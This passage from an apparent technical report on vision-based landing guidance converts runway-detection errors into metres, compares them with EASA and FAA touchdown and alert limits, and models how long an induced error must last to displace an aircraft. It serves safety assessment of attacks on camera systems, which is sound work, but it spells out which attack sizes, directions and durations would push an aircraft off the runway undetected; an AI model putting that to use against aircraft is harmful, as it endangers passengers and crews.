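| Autopilot or guided manual flight, Categories II and III (FAA) | 25 µA: as above, and 18 m at the threshold for Category III | 35 µA or 12 ft, whichever is greater: 3.7 m at 200 and 100 ft |
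| Area navigation with a value of 0.3 nautical miles (UK CAA) | 278 m | not part of this limit |
| Air taxi (García Crespillo and colleagues) | 0.5 m, assumed | 0.5 m, assumed |

Apart from the air taxi value, these are the largest errors that a regulator accepts, not typical performance. The Category II and III tests do not cover a pilot who follows the deviation needles by hand without steering commands, as someone might with an advisory camera display. That pilot's accuracy probably varies more. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots who hand-flew an ILS approach from the needles, concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills, so recent practice matters to accuracy as well as the display.

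Owen (1993) studied the lateral positions of aircraft on ILS approaches to Memphis and how they varied with visibility, wind, aircraft type, autopilot performance and the width of the localizer beam. Positions measured relative to the runway centreline show TSE, which already includes navigation error, so treating them as FTE and then adding navigation error counts it twice.

The same limits show the effect of an induced error when a pilot takes over from the camera at the decision height. EASA requires an alert when the indicated deviation exceeds a value from which the pilot could still land safely, and its standard lateral setting for Category II is 25 µA. At 100 ft, an aircraft can therefore be 19 m off the indicated path without triggering an alert. If an attack has shifted that path another 10 m in the same direction, the aircraft is 29 m from the centreline, beyond the edge of a 45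 m runway, and an alert that relies on the same camera does not trigger.

### The touchdown limits

For a system that guides the aircraft all the way down, the permitted deviation comes from where the wheels may touch the runway. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) defines an area on the runway, often called the landing box, and requires landings outside it to be improbable. The accompanying guidance gives acceptable probabilities for two cases. In one, every condition varies as it does in service. In the other, one condition, such as the aircraft's weight or the quality of the guidance signal, stays at its worst value while the others vary.

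| Outcome | All conditions vary | One condition at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m beyond the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown more than 823 m beyond the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | not applicable |
| Touchdown more than 914 m beyond the threshold | not applicable | 1 in 100,000 |
| Outboard landing gear more than 21 m from the centreline | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
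| Loads above the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 21 m limit is based on a runway 45 m wide, so it leaves 1.5 m between the outboard gear and the runway edge. EASA permits other values for wider or narrower runways.

An attack resembles a guidance signal stuck at its worst value, so 1 in 100,000 is the better standard. The FAA uses the same probability for landing short, long or too far to the side during an undetected satellite fault.

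Manufacturers cannot demonstrate a probability of 1 in a million by flying, so EASA expects a simulation of many landings with realistic winds, weights and equipment tolerances, and typically about 100 real landings to check the simulation. The estimated probabilities of the rarest outcomes therefore depend on how well the simulation represents unusual conditions, and the calculations below have the same weakness.

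### A sideways error at touchdown

If an aircraft's outboard gear is 5 m from the aircraft's centreline, that centreline can be up to 16 m from the runway centreline before the gear passes the 21 m limit. If the aircraft only just meets the requirement of 1 in a million, counting both sides, 16 m equals 4.89 standard deviations, so σ is 3.27 m.

The 3.27 m includes ordinary navigation error. In EASA's model of a Category III localizer, beam alignment has a standard deviation of 1.5 m at the threshold, and bends in the beam add about 1.7 m. Adding the variances gives a standard deviation of 2.3 m for navigation, which leaves 2.3 m for flying, so each gets about half of the total variance. In practice, navigation probably accounts for less, because a heavy aircraft cannot follow the quickest bends.

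A constant error of 5 m reduces the margin on one side from 16 m to 11 m, or 3.36 standard deviations. The probability of exceeding the limit rises from 1 in a million to about 3.9 in 10,000. With an 8 m error, the margin is 2.45 standard deviations and the probability is about 7.2 in 1,000. The table repeats the calculation for other errors and for a more accurate aircraft. Its last column shows the highest probability of a missed detection that keeps the overall risk at 1 in 100,000 for the less accurate aircraft, under the FAA's rule for faults.

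| Constant sideways error | Probability of exceeding the limit, σ = 3.27 m | Same, σ = 2 m | Highest acceptable probability that a monitor misses the error, σ = 3.27 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 1,000,000 | negligible | no monitor needed |
| 2 m | 9 in 1,000,000 | negligible | no monitor needed |
| 5 m | 3.9 in 10,000 | 2 in 100,000,000 | 2.6% |
| 8 m | 7.2 in 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 0.14% |
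| 10 m | 3.3 in 100 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 0.03% |

Without a monitor, an aircraft that barely qualifies can therefore accept a constant error of only about 2 m of the 16 m available at touchdown, because random errors take up nearly all of the rest. The spread of those errors matters as much as the size of the attack. An aircraft with σ = 2 m can accept about 7.5 m, so an assessor who doesn't know the aircraft's touchdown accuracy should give a range of results.

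If an assessor used the root-sum-square rule here, treating the 5 m as a random error with a 95% value of 5 m, the calculated probability would be about 1.2 in 10,000, less than a third of the correct figure.

The calculation assumes that touchdown positions follow a normal distribution centred on the runway, that the attack doesn't change their spread, and that the error lasts long enough for the aircraft to settle on the displaced path. It also assumes that neither the pilot nor another system corrects the path. Real distributions can have more extreme values than the normal curve, which would make the smallest calculated probabilities too low. The 8 m and 10 m results are more robust because they depend less on these extremes.

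The example also shows that meeting the tracking limits is not enough to ensure a safe landing. The FAA's 25 µA lateral limit corresponds to 18 m at the threshold. If an aircraft's 95% error equaled that limit, about 8% of its landings would exceed the 16 m margin. To meet the touchdown requirement, an aircraft must fly much more accurately than the tracking limit requires.

### A height error and the flare

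Each metre of height error moves the point where a 3° path meets the ground by about 19 m. The aircraft lands short if it is lower than the navigation system reports, and long if it is higher.

The FAA illustrates its method with a hypothetical aircraft that touches down 1,500 ft (457 m) beyond the threshold on average, with a standard deviation of 220 ft (67 m). Without a navigation fault, the 60 m limit is 5.9 standard deviations below the average, so a short landing is extremely unlikely. The probabilities below were calculated by applying the FAA's method to constant errors that leave the aircraft too low.

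| Aircraft lower than reported by | Average touchdown moves back by | Probability of landing before 60 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 95 m | 4 in 1,000,000 |
| 5.8 m | 110 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 m | 191 m | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 15 m | 286 m | 5 in 100 |

In the other direction, this aircraft can be about 9 m too high before the probability of landing beyond 914 m reaches 1 in 100,000. An assessor should therefore report both the size of the error and whether the attack makes the aircraft fly high or low.

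The 15 m row doesn't contradict ICAO's landing trials, because the pilots in those trials could see the runway and correct the path. Here the automatic system follows the false path to the flare, and about one landing in 20 is too short.

These figures also assume that the flare starts at the correct height above the ground. Most automatic landing systems start it using a radio altimeter, which measures the height directly beneath the aircraft. If the camera has placed the approach path too low, the flare and touchdown both happen 19 m earlier along the route per metre of error. The aircraft still has the normal height in which to slow its descent, so it touches down at a normal descent rate.

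The same error does more harm if the flare also relies on the camera's height estimate. The flare starts at the usual place along the route, but the aircraft is already too low. It has less height in which to slow its descent, so it lands harder and covers less distance than usual during the flare.

To show the difference, we assume that our airliner begins its flare at 50 ft while descending at 12.3 ft/s, slows its descent at a constant rate to 2 ft/s at touchdown, and keeps a ground speed of 140 knots over level ground.

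| Aircraft lower than reported by | Touchdown point and descent rate, flare on radio altitude | Touchdown point and descent rate, flare on camera height |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 502 m, 2 ft/s | 502 m, 2 ft/s |
| 5 m | 407 m, 2 ft/s | 247 m, 7.3 ft/s |
| 10 m | 311 m, 2 ft/s | 110 m, 10.1 ft/s |

EASA and the FAA both accept a touchdown descent rate limit of 10 ft/s, or the aircraft's certified limit if that is higher. A 10 m error in the camera's height therefore reaches this structural limit before the average touchdown point leaves the landing box. Real flare systems adjust continuously and aircraft slow down during the flare, so the exact values will differ. The 19 m rule is still too optimistic whenever the same false height controls both the approach path and the flare.

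A radio altimeter can also introduce error, because it measures height above whatever is beneath the aircraft, which may not be level with the runway. EASA tells manufacturers to investigate terrain such as a steep slope up to the runway or a 6 m sea wall 60 m before the threshold. On the correct path, our airliner starts its flare at the threshold, at a radio height of 50 ft. If it is 10 m low, it reaches that radio height about 76 m before the threshold, while still over the water and only 9 m above the runway, so the flare starts 6 m too low. The FAA requires manufacturers to include irregular terrain when they simulate the worst undetected guidance errors.

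### Two ways to derive a navigation requirement

Engineers can derive a navigation requirement from the performance of the instrument landing system (ILS) or from the requirements of the landing itself. In *Harmonisation of Category-III Precision Approach Navigation System Performance Requirements*, Schuster and Ochieng (2010) call these the "ILS Look-Alike" and "Autoland" methods.

With the ILS method, engineers convert the angular ILS specifications into metres at a chosen height and require the new system to have the same NSE. They don't need to know how accurately a particular aircraft flies. With the autoland method, they start from the acceptable probability of landing outside the box, allow for flying errors, and allocate the remainder to navigation errors.

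Schuster and Ochieng point out that both methods assume the same safety targets and the same type of error distribution, and that neither depends on a particular navigation technology. The results should therefore agree, but they differ for Category III. Schuster and Ochieng propose ways to reconcile the methods and the requirements.

The ILS monitor limits also disagree with the landing calculations above. A Category III localizer may shift by up to 6 m at the threshold before its monitor must act, but the aircraft that barely meets the touchdown requirement can accept a shift of only about 2 m. With a constant 6 m error, it would need a standard deviation of 2.3 m or less to keep the risk at 1 in 100,000.

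Vertically, the difference goes the other way, as the low-side monitor limit for the glide path is only 1.1 m at the threshold, while the FAA's hypothetical aircraft can be 5.8 m low. Much of this difference comes from the chosen height, because an ILS glide path error in metres shrinks as the aircraft descends. If a camera's height error stays constant instead, a limit copied from one height can be too strict or too lenient at another.

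For an attack study that reports only a position error and names no aircraft, the ILS method is the practical choice, as long as the assessor compares the errors at the same height. The autoland method is better for a camera that guides an aircraft to touchdown, because it connects the error to a landing. However, it requires the aircraft's touchdown distribution, and an assessor who assumes one should repeat the calculation with at least one other distribution.

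### The same method at a vertiport

García Crespillo and colleagues apply the landing-box approach to vertiports, the landing sites planned for air taxis. Their example shows how much a small landing area reduces the permitted navigation error.

They assume that the whole vehicle must be inside the final approach and take-off area when it reaches its hovering height. The largest vehicle they consider is 15.24 m across, so an area 1.5 times as wide leaves 3.81 m to spare on each side. They allow a 1 in a million probability of exceeding this margin, as for Category III landings, which gives a standard deviation of 0.78 m for TSE. The assumed flying error of 0.5 m at 95% has a standard deviation of about 0.26 m. Subtracting its variance from that of TSE leaves a standard deviation of 0.74 m for navigation, or a 95% accuracy of about 1.4 m.

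Flying error accounts for only about a tenth of the permitted variance here, compared with roughly half for the airliner using an ILS. This share depends entirely on the assumed flying error of 0.5 m. The study does not analyse FTE in detail, noting that it depends strongly on the vehicle. If the flying error were 1.5 m, the standard deviation left for navigation would fall to about 0.14 m.

The approach angle also changes the vertical requirement. On the 61° slope calculated in the paper, a metre of height error moves the arrival point by only about 0.55 m, compared with 19 m on an airliner's 3° path. Height errors matter mainly because the vehicle hovers just 3 m above the surface, so the paper's strictest vertical alert limit is 2.98 m.

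The paper also derives a horizontal alert limit of 3.93 m by multiplying the standard deviation of the navigation error by the factor for a probability of 1 in 10 million. This limit suits random errors, but it is larger than the 3.81 m margin. An attack that held the position error just inside the alert limit would put part of the vehicle outside the area on more than half of its approaches. The paper treats the edge of the area as if obstacles began there and keeps the surrounding safety area as an extra buffer, so a vehicle that left the area would not necessarily hit anything. But against a constant error, that buffer would be the only protection left.

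## Converting a runway-detection error into metres

Landing requirements are given in metres, but most studies of runway-detecting networks measure errors in pixels or in the overlap between bounding boxes. To convert a pixel error to metres, an assessor needs the camera's focal length, the aircraft's distance from the runway, and the method that turns image points into a position. Depending on these, the same pixel error can mean a few centimetres or several metres, and sometimes it changes the computed heading but not the position.

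### The pinhole relation

In the simplest model of a camera, all light passes through a single point, the pinhole, on its way to the sensor. An object and its image then form two similar triangles. If a runway corner is at range Z along the camera's axis and a distance X to the side of that axis, its image lies a distance x from the centre of the sensor, where

x / F = X / Z

F is the focal length. Dividing F by the width of a pixel gives the focal length in pixels, f. If the image of the corner moves by Δu pixels, the corner appears to have moved sideways by

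ΔX = Z × Δu / f

Bruvik and colleagues simulate a camera with a 25 mm lens and pixels 3.4 µm wide, so its focal length f is about 7,350 pixels. If our airliner carries this camera, then at 200 ft (61 m), about 870 m before the threshold, one pixel corresponds to 870 / 7,350 ≈ 0.12 m at the near corners of the runway. The Category I accuracies of 4 m vertically and 16 m laterally correspond to about 34 and 135 pixels.

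These values change with distance and the camera. At a height of 1,000 ft, 5.5 km before the threshold, one pixel covers 0.75 m. In *Vision-based Landing Guidance through Tracking and Orientation Estimation*, Ferreira, Pinto and colleagues calibrated the virtual camera used for the LARD images and obtained a horizontal focal length of about 3,400 pixels. With that camera, a 34-pixel shift seen from 870 m corresponds to 8.7 m, more than twice the distance with the 25 mm lens.

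An assessor must also know which image the pixels belong to, because many systems shrink the picture before passing it to the network. Balduzzi and colleagues enlarge the detector's box to three times its size and resize it to 128 by 128 pixels. From 200 ft, a runway 45 m wide and 3,000 m long fills a box of about 380 by 400 pixels in the 25 mm camera's image. The enlarged crop would be about 1,200 pixels across, so one pixel in the network's input would span about nine camera pixels, or 1.1 m at the threshold.

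### Displacement or rotation

The pinhole relation gives only a first estimate, because it treats one corner at a time. The far end of the runway is 3,870 m from the camera, where a pixel covers 0.53 m. If the airliner moves 4 m left, the near corners move 34 pixels to the right in the image, but the far corners move less than 8. If the camera instead turns 0.26° left, all four corners move 34 pixels to the right. An attack that shifts all four corners equally therefore looks like a camera rotation.

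How that shift affects a system's estimate depends on where the system gets the aircraft's orientation. In full-pose estimation, PnP finds both position and orientation from the image. In position-only estimation, other sensors supply heading, pitch and roll, and PnP finds only the position. Klushyn and colleagues describe both versions for their Airbus system. In their position-only version, the inertial reference system supplies the orientation, and two well-placed keypoints can be enough to find the position.

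The table shows the cross-track error each method would give for several 34-pixel shifts. The calculation assumes the 25 mm camera at 200 ft, an aircraft on the centreline, the same 45 m by 3,000 m runway, and a least-squares fit that weights all corners equally.

| Movement of the corners in the image | Position-only estimate | Full-pose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Near corners 34 pixels right, far corners 7.7 pixels right | 4.0 m left | 4.0 m left |
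| All four corners 34 pixels right | 4.7 m left | no displacement, heading wrong by 0.26° |
| Near corners 34 pixels right, far corners unchanged | 3.8 m left | 5.2 m left |
| Far corners 34 pixels right, near corners unchanged | 0.9 m left | 5.2 m right |

An error reported only as "34 pixels" could therefore correspond to anything from no cross-track error to more than 5 m in either direction. Position-only estimation is more predictable because it does not allow the movement to be interpreted as a turn.

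Full-pose estimation can also turn a vertical pixel error into a sideways position error. If one near corner moves up and the other moves down, the threshold line tilts and the estimated pose includes a roll error. At 61 m (200 ft) above the runway, a roll and a sideways displacement shift the corners horizontally in almost the same proportions, so each degree of roll error adds about 1.1 m of cross-track error. Roll was the least stable angle in the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, with standard deviations of 1.6° to 4.0°. Errors of that size would correspond to 1.7 to 4.3 m sideways at this height.

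### What one pixel is worth on each axis

Ordinary network errors differ from corner to corner. The next table therefore gives the standard deviation of the position error when each of the eight corner coordinates has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one pixel. The values are for the same camera and runway and use a linear approximation of the PnP calculation.

| Error | 200 ft, position-only | 200 ft, full-pose | 1,000 ft, position-only | 1,000 ft, full-pose |
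|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-track | 0.08 m | 0.27 m | 0.45 m | 6.4 m |
| Vertical | 0.21 m | 0.32 m | 2.3 m | 11 m |
| Along-track | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | 46 m | 120 m |

Knowing the orientation helps most far from the runway, where the near and far corners are at more similar distances. A displacement then moves them by similar amounts in the image, which makes it hard to tell from a rotation. Bruvik and colleagues point out that removing unknowns from a least-squares problem cannot make the remaining estimates less certain. Their protection levels also shrink about tenfold when the orientation is known.

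That benefit depends on the accuracy of the other sensors and of the camera's mounting. A heading error of 0.1° moves every corner 13 pixels from its expected position, which position-only estimation converts into 1.8 m of cross-track error at 200 ft. The same error in pitch produces about 3 m of vertical error, most of the 4 m allowed at the strict end of the Category I accuracy requirement. Klushyn and colleagues cite residual camera calibration errors as one reason their position uncertainties are less reliable than their corner uncertainties. Improving the network would not remove these sensor, mounting and calibration errors.

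An attack can also move the corners in a more harmful combination than random error would. If each coordinate moves by up to one pixel in the worst direction, the vertical error at 200 ft reaches 0.49 m with position-only estimation and 0.72 m with full-pose estimation. The corresponding cross-track errors are 0.14 m and 0.68 m.

Assessors can use these worst cases to screen published results quickly. With this camera at 200 ft, corner shifts of 5 pixels or less cannot produce a 4 m vertical error by either method. Shifts of 6 pixels can do so with full-pose estimation, compared with 34 pixels under the pinhole relation. A 10 m vertical error, the usual Category I alert limit, requires a shift of at least 14 pixels. If a study gives only the largest corner shift and no directions, the assessor can use the worst case as an upper bound, but should not report it as the error that the attack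 caused.

### From runway width to distance and height

A single camera cannot tell a large runway far away from a small one nearby, so the system needs a known dimension to set the scale. The most useful one is the runway's width, W. If the threshold appears w pixels wide, the pinhole relation gives the distance as

Z = f × W / w

If a runway appears 1% too wide, the computed distance to it is about 1% too short. At 200 ft, the threshold is about 380 pixels wide in the 25 mm camera's image, so one extra pixel of width shortens the computed distance by 2.3 m. At 1,000 ft, the threshold is 60 pixels wide, and one extra pixel shortens the distance by about 90 m.

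On a 3° path, only about 5% of such an along-track error becomes a vertical error, because the tangent of 3° is 0.052. If the system estimates the aircraft's height correctly but its distance wrongly by 90 m, it compares that height with a path height that is off by 4.7 m.

The 5% rule assumes that the height comes from another source, such as an altimeter. If the camera supplies both height and distance, a scale error changes them together. Suppose an attack makes the runway look so wide that the computed distance at 200 ft is 10% short, 785 m instead of 872 m. The correct path height at 785 m is 56.4 m.

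- With a correct height of 61.0 m from an altimeter, the aircraft appears to be 4.6 m above the path, and the autopilot descends.
- With a camera height that is also 10% short, 54.9 m, the aircraft appears to be 1.5 m below the path, and the autopilot climbs.

In this example, combining the camera with an accurate altimeter triples the path error and reverses its direction. The example also explains why the glide path angle stayed nearly correct in the Florida flight tests when a wrong runway width distorted both distance and height. The camera-only case still has a height error of 6.1 m, which would matter if the aircraft used that height to time its flare.

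Errors can also be measured in metres along the runway surface, which is a different quantity. Valentin and colleagues show an image in which their network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. From 200 ft, 184 m at the far end of a 3,000 m runway spans about 6 pixels in the 25 mm camera's image. That mistake would change the aircraft's computed height by less than 1 m with either method, so reporting it as a 184 m error would greatly exaggerate the danger to the approach.

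### Why detection scores cannot be converted

Studies that evaluate only the predicted box around the runway usually score it by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. It does not show the direction of the error, although landing requirements are several times stricter vertically than laterally.

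In an example viewed from 200 ft, the runway's true bounding box is about 380 pixels wide and 400 high. Two predicted boxes have the correct size, but one is 34 pixels too far right and the other is 36 pixels too low. Each has an IoU of 0.84. The example assumes that the runway corners move with the box and that the system estimates only position.

| Predicted box | IoU | Resulting position error |
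|---|---|---|
| 34 pixels too far right | 0.84 | 4.7 m cross-track |
| 36 pixels too low | 0.84 | 9 m vertical, 56 m along-track |

The cross-track error is less than a third of the 16 m Category I accuracy requirement. The vertical error is more than twice the strict 4 m requirement and close to the 10 m alert limit. With full-pose estimation, both boxes would give nearly the correct position but the wrong orientation. A third box, with the right centre but about 18 pixels too large on every side, would also score 0.84. It would cause no error if the next network still found the corners inside it.

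A detection can also count as successful despite a large position error. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, a common threshold for success. On a runway 45 m wide, that shift is 15 m, nearly the full Category I lateral accuracy requirement. At a threshold of 0.75, a sideways shift can still reach 6.4 m.

Average precision is even less directly related to position. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the predicted boxes by confidence and accepts them one at a time. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that match a runway, and recall is the share of runways found so far. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall. An attack can lower it by changing the boxes' confidence scores without moving the boxes. A detection rate contains still less information because it only counts the runways found.

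Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) show in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that a detector's score depends heavily on how success is defined. Two detectors tested on LARD images achieved average precisions of 96.88% and 98.13% when their boxes only had to overlap the runway sufficiently. The scores fell to 0.77% and 1.31% when each box also had to contain the entire runway, a requirement added because the next network cannot find corners that the crop has cut off.

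The second pair of scores overstates the detectors' weakness, because a box fails this test if it cuts off a single pixel, while practical systems add a margin before cropping. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, add 0.2 times the size of the box. When Zouzou and colleagues averaged over coverage requirements from 80% to 100% of the runway's box, the same detectors scored about 47% and 52%.

To make the boxes more dependable, they used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets an error margin from past mistakes. They measured how far the true edges lay outside the predicted ones on a separate set of images, then enlarged new boxes accordingly. They aimed to contain the runway in at least 70% of cases and achieved 74% to 77%. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels, depending on the detector and whether the margin was a fixed number of pixels or a percentage.

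Even this guarantee does not give an error in metres, because the size of a pixel in metres depends on distance and the study averages over all distances. If the 7-pixel margin is measured in pixels of the original LARD images, it corresponds to 1.8 m from 870 m away but 11 m from 5.5 km. The guarantee also requires new images to resemble those used to set the margin, and an attacker who alters the scene or the image breaks that condition.

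To convert a detection result into metres, an assessor needs at least:

- the horizontal and vertical movement of each corner, in pixels of a stated image;
- the focal length in pixels of that same image;
- the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and the runway's dimensions;
- the estimation method, including the source of the aircraft's orientation.

Simulators can supply most of the data needed for this conversion. *PASS* provides the aircraft's true position and orientation, a calibrated camera model, and the coordinates of the runway's corners and edge lines. A researcher can project the true corners into every image and compare them with the detected ones to measure the pixel error throughout the approach.

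### Accuracy without an attack

An assessor has to compare the error an attack causes with the system's accuracy when it is not under attack, but few developers publish that accuracy by axis and distance. Bougacha and colleagues note that published systems typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and that their developers rarely describe the intended operating conditions in detail.

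In flight tests by Balduzzi and colleagues, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3° of the GPS reference for most of the first Florida approach. They measured the glide path angle from a point 1 km beyond the threshold, so 0.3° corresponds to about 8 m of height at 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold and 25 m at 2 nautical miles. They assumed an uncertainty of 10 m for the GPS itself, so the comparison is too coarse to show whether the system met a 4 m requirement.

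The Stanford and Airbus system that Valentin and colleagues published in 2025 locates corners much more precisely. They trained it on about 10,000 LARD images and tested it on 1,261 others, using crops of 224 by 224 pixels. Its average corner error was 0.50 to 0.80 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks they built it on. With a more conventional output stage, the same three networks had errors of 1.46 to 10.59 pixels.

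The LARD camera's focal length allows an estimate of these errors in metres, which Valentin and colleagues do not give. From 200 ft, a 45 m by 3,000 m runway just fits into the crop at full resolution, so 0.50 to 0.80 pixels correspond to 0.13 to 0.20 m at the near corners. The table gives the standard deviations that full-pose estimation would produce from such errors, assuming they are independent and normally distributed.

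| Error | At 200 ft, 870 m from the threshold | At 1,000 ft, 5.5 km from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-track | 0.4 to 0.6 m | 9 to 14 m |
| Vertical | 0.4 to 0.7 m | 15 to 24 m |
| Along-track | 4 to 7 m | 160 to 260 m |

The values for 200 ft are well within the Category I accuracy requirements, but they are probably optimistic. They assume perfect camera calibration and runway data, and they leave out occasional large errors such as the misplaced far end. Valentin and colleagues also split the images at random, so the network had probably seen most of the test runways during training. The estimate for 1,000 ft assumes that the average pixel error is the same at every distance.

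Ferreira and colleagues measured larger errors with a full system. Their corner detector had an average precision of 94.59%, yet the mean error in distance to the runway ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 nautical miles (460 to 960 m) across four sets of about 30 images each. The sets covered two runways at distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles, and accuracy generally improved as the aircraft came closer. If another sensor supplied the height, these distance errors would correspond to vertical errors of 24 to 50 m under the 5% rule.

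Part of that error did not come from the network. When Ferreira and colleagues gave PnP the true corners, the mean distance error was still 0.03 to 0.07 nautical miles, or 56 to 130 m. The camera calibration may be responsible, because their horizontal and vertical focal lengths differ by 3%, which would be surprising for a computer-generated image. A 3% error in focal length causes a 3% error in the computed distance, or about 80 m at 1.5 nautical miles.

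A detector can therefore locate the runway corners to within a pixel and still give a distance that is wrong by hundreds of metres. Geometry explains much of the difference, because a distant runway is so narrow in the image that an error of a fraction of a pixel considerably changes its apparent distance. The 201 m median position error that Theau and Ducoffe measured without an attack is within the range calculated for 1,000 ft, although their images and network were different.

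An attack stands out more clearly when this ordinary error is small. At 200 ft, a 5 m cross-track error caused by an attack would be about ten times the standard deviation estimated for the Stanford and Airbus system. At 1,000 ft, the same 5 m error would be smaller than the normal variation between single images. A researcher can still measure it by running the system on the same images with and without the attack and averaging the differences over many frames.

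Accuracy without an attack also varies with light and weather. During the second Florida flight, the distance at which the Daedalean system first locked on to one runway fell from about 1.4 to just over 1 nautical mile as daylight faded. On the final landing, the light was well below the system's operating limits and it detected no runway. FAA pilots reported that they could still see the runway in the evening when the system did not detect it.

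The 2026 work by Klushyn and colleagues covers a wider range of conditions. Airbus trained and tested the system on more than a million real images, taken by day, at night and in twilight, from about 6,000 m out until touchdown. The reference positions came from differential GPS, which uses ground stations to correct satellite positioning. The predicted uncertainty regions around the runway corners matched the actual errors well. The corresponding position uncertainties were less reliable, especially at long range, where the linear approximation used to calculate them becomes inaccurate.

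Fog caused a more serious problem on an approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport. The fog was unlike the training data, and the system failed in several frames, but its predicted uncertainty did not consistently increase. Klushyn and colleagues warn that a filter combining the camera with other sensors would then give the bad position estimates too much weight.

An assessor cannot rely on the system's uncertainty estimates to tell whether its normal accuracy still applies. Researchers who test an attack in fog or at dusk also need images without the attack from the same conditions, or they will attribute errors to the attack that the fog or low light would have caused anyway.

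## Allowing for how long the error lasts

A position error from one camera image rarely moves an aircraft by the same amount, because the aircraft needs time to respond. The vision system's filter first reduces the error. The autopilot then banks the aircraft to move it sideways, or pitches it to change its height, and the aircraft has to fly on its new heading or slope for a while before it has moved far. The Daedalean system handles six images a second, so a single bad image is out of date before the aircraft has responded much.

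### A first-order response

The simplest useful model treats the filter, autopilot and aircraft as one system that closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each interval of time. If the vision system reports a constant error b for t seconds, the aircraft's displacement is about

d = b(1 − e^(−t/T))

T is the time constant. The aircraft has moved 63% of the way to the false path after T seconds and 95% of the way after 3T seconds.

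US rules for the microwave landing system offer a basis for choosing T. According to eCFR's *§ 171.303 Definitions*, engineers find the guidance errors that could displace an aircraft by filtering fast fluctuations out of the recorded error. These fluctuations move the control surfaces and the pilot's wheel but hardly change the aircraft's path. The filter increasingly suppresses fluctuations above a corner frequency of 0.5 radians per second laterally and 1.5 vertically. The reciprocals give a T of about 2 seconds laterally and 0.7 seconds vertically.

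The table applies the model to a 10 m error. The 5-second column is an assumption for a large aircraft that responds slowly.

| Duration of the error | Vertical, T = 0.7 s | Lateral, T = 2 s | Lateral, T = 5 s (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image (1/6 s) | 2.2 m | 0.8 m | 0.3 m |
| 1 s | 7.8 m | 3.9 m | 1.8 m |
| 2 s | 9.5 m | 6.3 m | 3.3 m |
| 5 s | 10 m | 9.2 m | 6.3 m |
| 12 s | 10 m | 10 m | 9.1 m |

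Suppose an attack shifts the reported position 10 m sideways for three consecutive images, or half a second. With a T of 2 seconds, the aircraft moves about 2.2 m, and four seconds after the error ends, only 0.3 m of that displacement remains. If the attack lasts 12 seconds, the aircraft moves the full 10 m and stays there until the error stops. That is far more than the 2 m of constant error allowable at touchdown for an aircraft that barely qualifies.

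How far the aircraft is displaced depends on the order of the bad images as well as their number. If an attack causes a 10 m error in every second image, the aircraft settles about 5 m off its path. If the error instead lasts 5 seconds, disappears for 5 seconds and returns, the displacement peaks at 9.2 m. Both attacks affect half of all images, so an assessor can't distinguish them if a study reports only a 50% success rate.

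### Where the model fails

The model overstates how far the aircraft moves during short errors because it assumes the aircraft reaches full speed instantly. An aircraft would need to accelerate at about 1.6 g to move 7.8 m vertically in one second. At 0.1 g, assumed here for an autopilot on approach, it would move 0.5 m in one second and 2 m in two. The short-duration figures, especially the vertical ones, are therefore best used as cautious upper estimates.

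The model also leaves out momentum. A real aircraft is still drifting when the error ends, so its largest displacement comes later. It may also overshoot the false path, particularly if the error keeps changing direction at close to the aircraft's natural frequency.

The model also assumes that b stays constant, but with the 25 mm camera, a steady 34-pixel shift of the near corners produces an error that shrinks from about 25 m at 1,000 ft to 4 m at 200 ft. As the error shrinks, the aircraft moves back towards the centreline with a delay. The model puts it 4.7 m off the centreline at 200 ft with a T of 2 seconds, and 5.7 m off with a T of 5 seconds. Converting only the image error at 200 ft to metres would miss the extra offset caused by this delay.

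The most serious failure occurs when a disturbance makes the autopilot change mode. ATSB's *Descent below glideslope involving Boeing 767, VH-XQU near Sydney Airport* (2026), an Australian government investigation, describes how two taxiing A380s disturbed the glide slope signal in September 2025 as a Boeing 767 was joining the glide path. The autopilot detected the interference and settled into a steep descent, averaging 1,650 ft a minute for about a minute after the first warnings. The aircraft ended up roughly 1,000 ft below the glide path. A first-order model, in which the displacement never exceeds the error, cannot predict this deviation.

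### Twelve seconds to the threshold

Our airliner descends about 3.8 m a second. It takes about 65 seconds to descend from 1,000 ft to 200 ft, but only 12 seconds to descend from 200 ft (61 m) to 50 ft (15 m) at the threshold. The last 50 ft of that descent take 4 seconds.

An early error does less harm because the autopilot can steer back once the camera gives the correct position again. In the first-order model, the displacement fades at the same rate as it grew. The next table shows how much remains at the threshold.

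| Height at which the error ends | Time to threshold | Remaining, T = 2 s | Remaining, T = 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 77 s | none | none |
| 200 ft | 12 s | 0.2% | 9% |
| 100 ft | 4 s | 13% | 45% |

An aircraft that is 10 m off when the error ends at 100 ft would therefore still be between 1.3 and 4.5 m off at the threshold. It would also be banking just before the flare to get back to the centreline.

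The Sydney crew had time to recover even from a very large deviation. The aircraft was still about 16 km from the runway when it levelled off, and 108 seconds passed between the first pitch-down and the go-around. From 200 ft, the same rate of descent would have brought it to the ground in about 7 seconds.

In Chicago in 2018, a departing aircraft distorted the localizer signal while a Boeing 747 was landing automatically. In a simulation described in the US NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the deviation began a quarter of a mile before the threshold, a distance our airliner would cover in about 6 seconds. The 747 drifted left, touched down with its left main gear beyond the runway edge, and rolled into the grass before going around.

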